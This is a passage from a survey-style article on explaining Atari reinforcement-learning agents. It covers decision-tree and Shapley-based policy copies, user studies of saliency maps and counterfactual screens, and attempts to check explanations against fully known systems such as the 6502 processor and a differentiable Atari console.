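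*J*(copy) − *J*(original) ≥ *A* − γ*D*² / (2(1 − γ)³)

*A* is the average advantage of the copy's actions as measured by the original's values. *D* is the largest total difference between the two sets of action probabilities in any situation. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies *D*² by 495,000. If *D* is 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 4,950, even though no policy can collect more than 100 in discounted reward when each reward is at most 1. The guarantee is therefore useless unless the copy is almost identical to the original everywhere. A less exact copy may still play well, but researchers would have to test it.

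### Copies built from Shapley values

Another group of methods starts by measuring how much each input feature contributes to a decision. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a team *N* of *n* players, player *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ], with the sum over all groups *C* of players other than *i*

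Here *v*(*C*) is what group *C* would win without the others. The formula averages how much player *i* adds to the winnings when the players join one at a time, over every possible order. For a policy, the players are features, and *v*(*C*) is the policy's average output over the situations it encounters in which the features in *C* have their known values.

Suppose we estimate the probability that an agent moves up as 0.5 when we know neither of two features, 0.7 when we know only the first, 0.6 when we know only the second, and 0.9 when we know both. The first feature adds 0.2 if we learn it first and 0.3 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The second feature adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

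SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao, uses these values to build a readable policy, but it originally handled only tasks with two actions and a few named inputs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it to Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, a chase through a desert. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO agents whose convolutional layers condense the screen into 16 numbers, then recorded 1,000 episodes.

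Their method calculates the 16 Shapley values for each recorded situation and sorts the situations into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks a situation about equally far from both centres, on the assumption that the agent is close to switching actions there. The original SILVER infers the action for each of these situations from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous when there are many clusters. Qian and Zhao instead use the action the trained network chooses, which they call RL-guided labelling. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled situations.

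Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs of actions, so a model with 16 inputs had only 36 training examples. Even so, the tree copied from the PPO agent scored slightly higher than the agent itself. Trees generally did best and linear regression worst.

In a successor named ReShap, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the selected examples and trained the copies on every recorded situation. ReShap still calculates Shapley values to describe which features matter, but they no longer affect the copy. These are the copies' scores as percentages of the original agents' scores:

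| Copy | Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | RoadRunner, DQN | RoadRunner, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 100% | about 100% | 98.9% | 102.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.1% | 74.1% | 90.5% | 107.0% |
| Linear regression | 41.9% | 64.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number. If the evidence is split between actions 2 and 8, it predicts something near 5, which may be an unrelated move.

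The table omits the A2C agents because each one chose a single action throughout. The decision trees that copy them therefore have no splits and match them perfectly.

### What does agreement with the original establish?

Both papers measure fidelity as the share of situations in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Fidelity doesn't reliably predict how well the copy plays. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. A tree agreed with the DQN in RoadRunner only 54.7% of the time, yet it scored higher than the DQN. A copy that outscores the original may be a useful player, but it clearly plays differently from the original.

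High agreement between a decision tree and a network doesn't show that their choices depend on the same things. Suppose a Pong network moves its paddle to follow the opponent's, and we fit a tree to its choices using only the ball's position. In normal play, the tree could agree with the network nearly all the time, but its rule would be the wrong explanation for the network's moves. We could test this by holding the opponent still and checking whether the two still agree.

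ReShap's copies learn only from situations that the original agent reached, and measuring their fidelity in similar situations can't reveal where they differ from the agent in other situations. VIPER also trains on situations reached by the copy's own play, which are more varied but still come from the normal game.

### Can people understand the features?

ReShap's tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. If it isn't, the tree tests feature 7 and then feature 11, and outputs action 7 if they are at most 1.97 and 20.08 respectively. Each step is easy to follow, but nobody knows what the features represent. They come from the network's convolutional layers, and feature 13 could reflect a ghost, a corner of the maze or a mixture of things.

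Qian and colleagues had a multimodal language model describe the trees in words. They asked it for a reason in terms of the game, but its explanation of this decision only restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. They acknowledge that the features lack meaning and hope to find better ones using models that combine vision and language. When they applied ReShap to LunarLander, a non-Atari task whose inputs are quantities such as height and speed, the tree's tests were meaningful, so the difficulty in Ms. Pac-Man comes from the encoder rather than the tree.

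Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. In both studies, people saw a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action it would output in four situations. The researchers recorded the participants' answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One question in the ReShap study gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. These values don't fit the ReShap tree, which starts with feature 13 and has much smaller thresholds. They fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper, which leads to action 7 when feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 at most 6,694.6. The ReShap study therefore seems to have tested Qian and Zhao's older tree.

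Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer this question without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man. Correct answers show that people can follow the tree, but not that they understand why the agent turns left or could predict its next move from the screen. Qian and Zhao say their method substantially improves human understanding, but the listed measures include no comparison with people who didn't have the tree. Trust ratings are also weak evidence of understanding, because people may trust a tidy diagram whether or not it matches the network.

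### Readable agents on changed games

A readable policy can still be a bad one, as the Pong shortcut showed. But when Blüml and colleagues tested agents on easier versions of the games, SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of 15 games. Their overall drop of about 20% was the smallest of any agent in the study. In Freeway, SCoBots made about 30 crossings in normal traffic and 41 when the cars stood still. An agent that fed a similar list of objects into an ordinary network made none when the cars stood still. The relations or the simpler policy may have helped SCoBots, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

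SCoBots also started from lower scores in some games, so their scores had less room to fall. In Breakout they scored only about 21 points, with or without a change of colour, whereas the ordinary PPO agent scored 391 in the original game. Their success in Freeway was unusual, since object-centric agents mostly failed when a change affected how a game works.

### The cost of extractors and large trees

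Most of these agents depend on OCAtari, which reads the game's memory, and a robot with a camera would have no such memory to read. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable extractor by hiding 5% of the objects and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The small networks still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers didn't run this test on the trees, so it remains unclear how much such errors would affect a tree's decisions, which depend on sharp thresholds.

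Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a neural network that learns to find objects without labels, and used a set of rules to choose actions. The agent no longer needs access to the game's memory, but part of it is a neural network again. If that network mistakes a missile for a diver, the rules will still be readable, but they will describe an object that isn't there.

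Relations also take longer to compute when there are many objects, because three objects make only three pairs but 20 make 190. Unguided SCoBots took about 25 hours to train on Seaquest, compared with 11 hours for the pixel-based agent and 9 hours for guided SCoBots, which computed fewer relations.

The trees can also become too large to read. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight endings, while one with ten levels can have 1,024. A person can still trace a single decision through the larger tree, but can hardly take in the whole policy. The ReShap paper shows its trees cut down to three levels so they fit on the page, but its scores come from the full trees.

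## Do explanations help people judge an agent?

In the SILVER and ReShap studies, people could work out a decision tree's output without learning anything about the agent. A better test is to have people answer a question about the agent whose answer the researchers already know, such as whether it has a flaw. Few papers test explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

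The Atari studies measure whether people are satisfied with an explanation and whether they can predict the agent's actions, identify its goal, or find its flaw. An explanation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

### Spotting a planted flaw

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two of their Breakout agents, one that copied its moves from the hint pixels and one that had to use the game itself. The students watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps, and said each time which agent had the more robust strategy:

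| Answer | Ordinary videos | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The sound agent | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that copied the hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

After seeing the maps, 21 students said that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. At least three of them still didn't choose the other agent as more robust, so people can notice what an agent uses without seeing it as a problem.

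Only seven more students chose the sound agent with the maps than without them. Greydanus and colleagues report just the totals, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the sound agent and nobody switched away, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, it would occur 6.5% of the time. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the share who were right with maps runs from about 41% to 74%. Everyone also saw the maps second, so some students may have changed their minds just from watching the videos again.

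When a flaw is planted, the correct answer is known, but this flaw was conspicuous, and several students mentioned "the green dots". The survey is reasonable evidence that saliency maps can help some non-experts see a flaw like this, but it didn't measure how often they would find one that nobody had planted. The maps of the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle would probably have looked fine to these students.

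### Redrawing the screen until the agent would act differently

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) show people the actual screen beside a slightly altered one intended to make the agent choose a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed. This suggests that the enemy was a reason for the original move.

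A neural network called a generator draws the altered screen:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Its training penalises it if another network can work out the agent's action probabilities from them, so the numbers mostly describe things that have no bearing on the agent's choice.
2. The generator learns to redraw the screen from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in whatever the 16 numbers leave out.
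3. To explain a decision, the software keeps the 16 numbers but replaces the probabilities with ones that favour another action, *a′*. The generator then draws a screen to match.

Setting the probability of *a′* to 100% could produce an unrealistic picture, because the agent rarely outputs such probabilities. The software instead starts from *w*₀, a compressed version of the agent's last hidden layer, and searches for a point *w* that minimises

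‖*w* − *w*₀‖² + log(1 − π(*a′* | *w*))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as *a′* becomes more likely. The generator receives the action probabilities at the point where the search ends.

The generator has learned what screens usually look like, but it doesn't run the game, so its screens can break the rules. In a Seaquest example, it drew two submarines although no training screen contained two, apparently because the changed probabilities fitted a submarine in either place. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear, since leaving out a few pixels barely affects the training error. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man screen made with this method in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing. An impossible screen, like a blurred or blacked-out one, may reveal little about how the agent plays.

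Olson and colleagues tested the method on 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. They trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, but masked the part of one agent's input that showed its own ship. Participants watched both agents play, guessed which one was malfunctioning, studied ten explanations of each agent and then answered again. Half of them saw generated screens, while the other half saw real screens that the software picked from 25 million recorded steps because the agent's activations were similar but its action was different.

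| Explanation | Chose the flawed agent, before | Chose the flawed agent, after | Also named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody had named the flaw from the videos alone. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance (p = 0.14). One passage in the paper calls it a significant improvement, which contradicts the paper's table. The real screens could all occur in the game, but many differed from the original in several ways at once, which confused people.

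The ship never moved in the screens generated for the flawed agent, so participants could find the flaw by noticing which object always stayed the same. They also had only four objects to choose from and knew that one agent was faulty, whereas someone checking a new agent wouldn't know whether it had a flaw.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) later checked whether generated screens change the agent's action as intended. They used the published code to make new screens for the same two agents. The normal agent chose the intended action on 18% of them and the flawed agent on 17%, roughly the chance rate with six actions. The test may have lowered these figures, because the agents take four successive frames as input but were given four copies of one, so nothing appeared to move. But a new method reached 70% and 53% in the same test.

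The new method sorts recorded screens by the action the agent chose and trains a generator to convert a screen from one group to another, much as image software can turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. A second network classifies the result as real or fake and predicts which action it belongs to. Training also requires that converting the screen back restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Because the second network only imitates the agent, a screen it assigns to the new action can still leave the agent's choice unchanged. Across five agents for two games, between 30% and 54% of the converted screens failed to change the agent's action as intended.

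Methods of this kind are still rare. Saulières counts five among 54 works that explain single actions, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari.

### Working out what an agent is trying to do

An agent can also have an unexpected goal without being defective. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

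Researchers recruited 133 people online and showed four groups short clips of each agent. Two groups saw random moments. The other two saw varied moments, selected by an algorithm, at which the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps overlaid on the clips. Participants chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong choices. They then picked the better player from each of three pairs of agents, where guessing would give 1.5 correct answers on average.

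| Clips | Score for objects | Correct comparisons, out of 3 | Satisfaction after choosing objects, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 1.6 | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 2.0 | 3.12 |
| Selected | 2.50 | 2.1 | 3.63 |
| Selected, with maps | 2.55 | 2.1 | 3.52 |

Selecting the clips significantly improved people's choice of objects, with or without maps. The maps made no significant difference to either task, though they may have helped a little when people described the strategies in their own words (p = 0.088), mainly because more people realised that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant, quoted in a shorter version of the paper, didn't know whether to prefer an AI that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area, and a map doesn't show which is better.

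Huber, Demmler and colleagues ran a similar study with their generated screens and analysed the answers of 81 people. For each of three agents, participants earned a point if they identified its most important object and chose no wrong one. Those who saw only the original screens averaged 0.80 points, compared with 1.18 for those who also saw screens from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 for those who saw screens from the new method. The researchers excluded seven of 30 people from the last group and none from the first. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered screens, which couldn't apply to the first group, which had none. This may have left the last group with more attentive participants.

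Better understanding of the agents didn't help people choose between them. All three groups did about equally well at choosing which agent should play on their behalf to score points or to survive. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the others, but scored 944 points, compared with 2,036 for the agent trained on the normal score. Someone could recognize that it avoids ghosts and still wrongly expect it to score more.

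Another approach has the agent learn a separate value for each source of reward, so that people can compare these values. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested this on Pac-Man. Participants reached about 60% of the maximum score in a comparable task, but the method works only for agents designed for it.

In 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 participants saw situations with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from these four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

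| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. SARFA is designed to explain one move rather than a goal, so this doesn't show that its maps were inaccurate. But as in the 2021 study, people learned more about an agent's strategy from well-chosen examples of its play than from heat maps. The study had no attention checks after the introductory questions, and some participants said they were confused, so more careful participants might have done better.

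### Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy

Towers and colleagues' participants gave the videos and the descriptions of the next action similar ratings, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When participants were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 21% of the time. Participants rated the reward forecasts lowest, but their answers using them were the second most accurate. In Olson and colleagues' study, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real screens and became no better at finding the flawed agent.

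People can also dislike an explanation that helps them. The participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's screens understood the agents about twice as well as those who saw no altered screens, but they were no more satisfied, and the test results suggest they were less satisfied. Some complained about visual glitches.

The measures sometimes agree. In the 2021 study, selected clips improved both understanding and satisfaction. Outside Atari, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that explanations of a team of search-and-rescue agents improved people's predictions as well as their ratings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who saw how the situation would have had to differ were better at finding why an agent failed, and were more satisfied and trusting. Satisfaction is worth measuring because people may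 ignore an explanation they dislike, but it can't replace a test with right and wrong answers. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends using both.

### Would a persuasive but wrong explanation pass?

A wrong explanation could easily satisfy people, because a satisfaction rating doesn't depend on what the agent does. It would be especially convincing if it matched what they already believed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an Amidar agent that appeared to hide until enemies had passed, although such agents were brittle when the game changed. Someone who had watched the agent would probably welcome an explanation that described hiding as a tactic.

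A wrong explanation can also pass a prediction test if it gives the wrong reason for the right move. For example, "it follows the ball" would pass for a Pong agent that actually copies its opponent. Gyevnar and Towers add that the next action may be easy to guess, and that some explanations include it. More answer options make guessing harder. In one example from *CausalXRL* (2026), which uses a strategy game, people choose between eight plans. But extra options don't help if a wrong explanation points to the right plan. To detect that kind of error, people would have to predict what the agent does in a changed game.

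A flaw-finding test is harder to pass with a wrong explanation. If a saliency map of the hint-copying agent had highlighted the ball instead of the hints, more students would probably have chosen the wrong agent. But the explanation only has to be right about the flaw being tested. Olson and colleagues' screens helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed agent, even though screens made by the same method mostly failed to produce the intended action. To help people find the flaw, the screens needed only to indicate correctly that the ship's position didn't matter to the agent. If the agent had also had a second flaw that the screens concealed, the test would not have revealed it. These studies also didn't include pairs of sound agents, so they didn't measure how often an explanation leads people to see a flaw that isn't there.

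## Can an explanation be checked against a known right answer?

The researchers who asked people to find a flawed agent knew the right answer because they had made the flaw themselves. For an ordinary trained agent, there is no known right answer to check an explanation against. Researchers can read all 1.7 million weights of a DQN, but they have no independent account of what the weights do together. An explanation can therefore be plausible and satisfy its users even when it is wrong.

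Researchers mostly rely on substitutes for a known right answer. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a common one is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. The insertion test that Huber and colleagues used is similar, and its results depended on what filled the hidden parts of the screen. Qian and colleagues instead score their decision trees on agreement with the original policy, which is "treated as the ground truth", but a tree can make the same choice as the policy for different reasons.

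Researchers can also try a method on a complicated system that people already understand completely. They have done this twice with the Atari console.

### A game processor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, which is nearly identical to the Atari 2600's processor. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation tracks every transistor and wire and can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

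Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves or combines bytes held in small stores called registers, and repeats. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would recover any of this hierarchy.

One experiment imitated lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. The experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and tested whether the processor still drew each game's first frame.

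| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are specialized "Donkey Kong transistors". A game probably survives a fault if its opening instructions don't depend on the faulty part, so a transistor that matters for only one of these three games could matter for many others.

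They also compared the brightness of the latest pixel with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as a neuron in the visual system might. But none of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because both quantities vary between stages of the game. The same doubt applies to the submarine unit in the Seaquest agent.

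Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

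Jonas and Kording then compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but finding them reveals little about how the processor adds two numbers. The comparison also favored the method, because they chose the number of patterns that gave the most interpretable results.

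The remaining analyses had similar problems. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these are by-products of the computation.

The choice of task was part of the problem. Starting a game uses many parts of the processor at once, so a failure to start doesn't show what the damaged part does. Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. They could also have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. The same advice applies to Atari agents. A normal game of Pong involves following the ball, moving the paddle and estimating the score together, whereas keeping the opponent's paddle stationary tests one specific idea.

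Jonas and Kording judged the results using their own knowledge of processors and did not score how much of the design each method recovered. They also warn against generalizing too readily from a processor to a brain, and a trained network differs from a processor too. Still, the study shows that a method can find clear, repeatable patterns in a system while missing how it works. Neuroscientists were divided about the work when Jonas presented it at a workshop, and some said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

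### Why damaging one part at a time can mislead

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the lesion experiment with a network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network, which has only 19 units. It receives 12 numbers that summarize two frames and chooses among six actions. It averaged 337 points, while random play averaged 148, so it had learned something but was a weak player.

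Removing unit 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score. But cutting only the unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. It seems odd that losing one connection should be worse than losing the whole unit.

Unit 0 is the output for "do nothing". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, the unit becomes so active that its output exceeds those for the other actions, and the agent stops playing. If the whole unit is removed, the agent can't choose to do nothing, which lowers the score only a little. Cutting both the excitatory input and the self-connection restored the score.

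Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated Shapley values for the network's parts by damaging them in many combinations. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important unit in the network. Removing it from the intact network really does little harm, but its average contribution across damaged versions of the network is large. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the single-lesion results as biased, but the two methods measure different things. Neither method shows that the unit stands for doing nothing. The researchers learned that by following the activity through the network, which is feasible with 19 units and much harder with a DQN's hundreds of units and filters.

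### A console that can be differentiated

Jonas and Kording couldn't test gradient maps, because a processor works with whole bits and has no useful gradients. Maier and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 by rebuilding the Atari 2600 so that gradients can pass through it. They wrote two versions, JUTARI and JAXTARI, with coding agents doing much of the programming. JAXTARI runs the original cartridge code, unlike the similarly named JAXtari from Delfosse and colleagues, which uses newly written code for each game.

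Some operations are easy to convert. To read a byte, the console needs an address *a*, and Maier and colleagues write the read as a dot product between the memory *r* and a list that contains a 1 at that address and 0 everywhere else:

read(*r*, *a*) = **1**ₐ · *r* = *r*ₐ

If the memory holds (7, 20, 5, 9) and the console reads the third byte, the calculation is (0, 0, 1, 0) · (7, 20, 5, 9) = 5. An ordinary read gives the same value, but this expression also has a gradient with respect to the memory, (0, 0, 1, 0). Raising the third byte by 1 would raise the result by 1, and changing the other bytes would not affect it. The cartridge's code is also in memory, so one can ask which byte of the program affected a certain pixel.

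Decisions are harder. A processor may jump to another part of the program if some flag is set, and there is no such thing as half a jump. Suppose that the next instruction is at address 100 and the jump would add 20. The soft version of this decision multiplies the 20 by a gate *g* between 0 and 1:

soft address = 100 + 20*g*, where *g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*z*))

Here *z* is 1 if the condition for jumping holds and −1 if it doesn't, and α controls how sharp the gate is. With α = 6 and *z* = 1, the gate is 0.9975 and the soft address is 119.95. A real processor would go to 120, and an error of this kind could derail the program. To prevent it, Maier and colleagues use a straight-through estimator:

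result = soft + stop(hard − soft)

During the forward run, this gives 119.95 + 0.05 = 120, the hard value. When the software calculates gradients, "stop" makes it treat the correction as a constant, so the gradient comes entirely from the soft version. The program therefore runs as it would on the ordinary console, but with an approximate gradient where the true one would be zero or undefined.

The approximate gradient depends on α, a setting that doesn't exist in the real machine. In this example, the gradient of the address with respect to *z* is about 4.2 if α is 2, about 0.30 if α is 6, and less than a millionth if α is 20, although the program runs identically in all three cases. So even when the machine is completely known, such a gradient has no single correct size.

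Maier and colleagues compared both versions with Xitari, the emulator behind the original DQN work. On all 64 games they tried, memory matched exactly over 30 frames after start-up (half a second of play), and the screens matched exactly over 60 frames (one second). They also prove that the soft and hard modes of their console always agree, but this doesn't prove that either agrees with Xitari for a whole game. Discrepancies can appear well after the first second. When they tested a variant without the straight-through correction, one run of a game stayed exact for about 40 seconds before its first error.

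### The joystick in Space Invaders

As a demonstration, Maier and colleagues calculated how the Space Invaders screen depends on the joystick. The right answer is obvious, because pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. But the plain gradient was zero at every pixel, which wrongly suggests that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

The gradient is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number of columns. It can be at column 50 or 51 but nowhere between, so a tiny push doesn't move it. The straight-through estimator doesn't help, because it carries gradients through the values the console uses, such as colours and shapes, but not through the column where it places an object.

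They therefore added a sampler, which calculates gradients as if the cannon could sit between columns. At position 50.3, for example, the picture would blend 70% of the cannon at column 50 with 30% of the cannon at column 51. A small shift to the right brightens one edge of the cannon and darkens the other. With the sampler, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon's edges. They also ran the calculation backwards, from "move the cannon right" to the joystick, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and zero for up and down. The signs and zeros match the game's controls.

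A gradient map can miss this kind of influence completely. A milder version of the problem can occur in a DQN, whose units output zero when their input is negative. While a unit outputs zero, it passes back no gradient, even if a larger change to the screen would activate it.

The demonstration is not evidence that gradient methods can discover how an unfamiliar system works, because Maier and colleagues added the sampler exactly where they knew the plain gradient would fail. Someone who didn't know the wiring might have accepted the zero or put a sampler somewhere else. Pushing the joystick and seeing what moves is a much simpler experiment and gives the same answer.

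They say that they studied the machine, not a learned agent, and that they did not rank any explanation methods. As a natural next step, researchers could rank several methods by using each to identify, for instance, which byte of memory sets the cannon's position, then checking the answers against the program. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that uses the console this way.

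### Knowing the game and knowing the agent

Even a perfect account of the console wouldn't show how an agent uses the screen, because the agent is a separate network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanations of a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, by comparing them with reference explanations derived from the physics. The two agreed least where the network's forecasts were best, so an explanation can differ from the physics even when the network performs well. Similarly, if a saliency map for a Pong agent doesn't highlight the ball, the rules of Pong aren't enough to show that the map is wrong.

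Other kinds of ground truth cover part of what one would want to know:

| Source of the right answer | What researchers know | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the game's memory | What is on the screen | Whether the agent uses it |
| A planted cue | Which shortcut was available | How far the agent relies on it, and what else it uses |
| A chosen reward | What training encouraged | What the agent learned to pursue |
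| An agent with readable rules | The full rule for choosing actions | Whether a method that works here also works on a large network |
| A known processor | The whole mechanism | Whether the result carries over to a trained network |

Labels read from a game's memory are the easiest to obtain in large numbers, but they describe only the game. Delfosse and colleagues call the list of objects on the screen "ground truth", and AtariARI supplies similar labels for probes.

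Researchers can learn more about an agent by planting cues. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with hint pixels, and a good saliency map of those agents should highlight those pixels. The researcher still has to check that the agent came to rely on the cue, for example by lighting a different hint pixel and seeing whether the move changes.

Some researchers choose the agent's reward instead. Towers and colleagues did this with the four Ms. Pac-Man goals, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) does it in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One Crafter agent earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for carrying more items, and a third lost reward for attacking monsters. A good explanation should reveal these differences instead of repeating general facts about the game. Explanations are scored by having a language model read them and predict what the agent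 will do in a new situation. But an agent may not learn exactly what its reward encouraged. The third agent might have learned to keep away from monsters, and then "it avoids attacking" would describe its reward better than its policy. Predicting its actions might not distinguish that description from "it keeps away from monsters" unless the new situations include a monster within reach.

Agents with readable rules avoid this problem, because one can look up why they acted. Maier and colleagues argue that such systems are too simple to test an explanation method properly, but that seems too strong. Suppose software finds the two paddles in the Pong image, and a decision tree plays by comparing their heights. A researcher can make a saliency map of this agent by blurring parts of the screen, as easily as for a neural network. If the map highlights the ball and not the opponent's paddle, the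 method has failed on an easy case, and there is little reason to trust it on a hard one. Passing would be weaker evidence, since a network may combine its inputs in ways that a short tree does not.

### Is there only one right answer?

Checking an explanation against a known answer assumes that a fully known system has a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list and try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

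There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and accept either. The two procedures give the same answer for every input, so they can differ only in their intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues looked for those steps inside the network by matching groups of units to the intermediate values of a proposed procedure. They then replaced those units' activations with ones from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. More than one procedure passed this test perfectly, and a single procedure could match several different groups of units. When they instead searched for small parts of the network that could perform the whole task alone, they found many, each with several valid interpretations.

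The tests Méloux and colleagues used were too permissive to pick out one explanation. Missing data can't be why several explanations passed, because the researchers knew every weight in the networks. They discuss either accepting several explanations, as long as each lets people predict or control the network, or adopting stricter criteria.

This matters more for some claims about Atari agents than for others. Whether a Pong agent's moves depend on the opponent's paddle has a definite answer, which one can find by moving only that paddle and watching what the agent does. It may be much harder to establish that the agent first predicts where the ball will land and then compares that point with its own paddle, because a different series of steps might fit the same activations and pass the same tests. The networks in this study are tiny, and it is unclear whether a network the size of a DQN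 would allow more rival explanations or fewer.

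## What can play reveal about an agent's reasoning?

Most people who judge an Atari agent have only watched it play. Play is good evidence of what an agent can do in the normal game, but much weaker evidence of how it does it, because many different rules can produce the same moves. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation.

### Two rules for Pong

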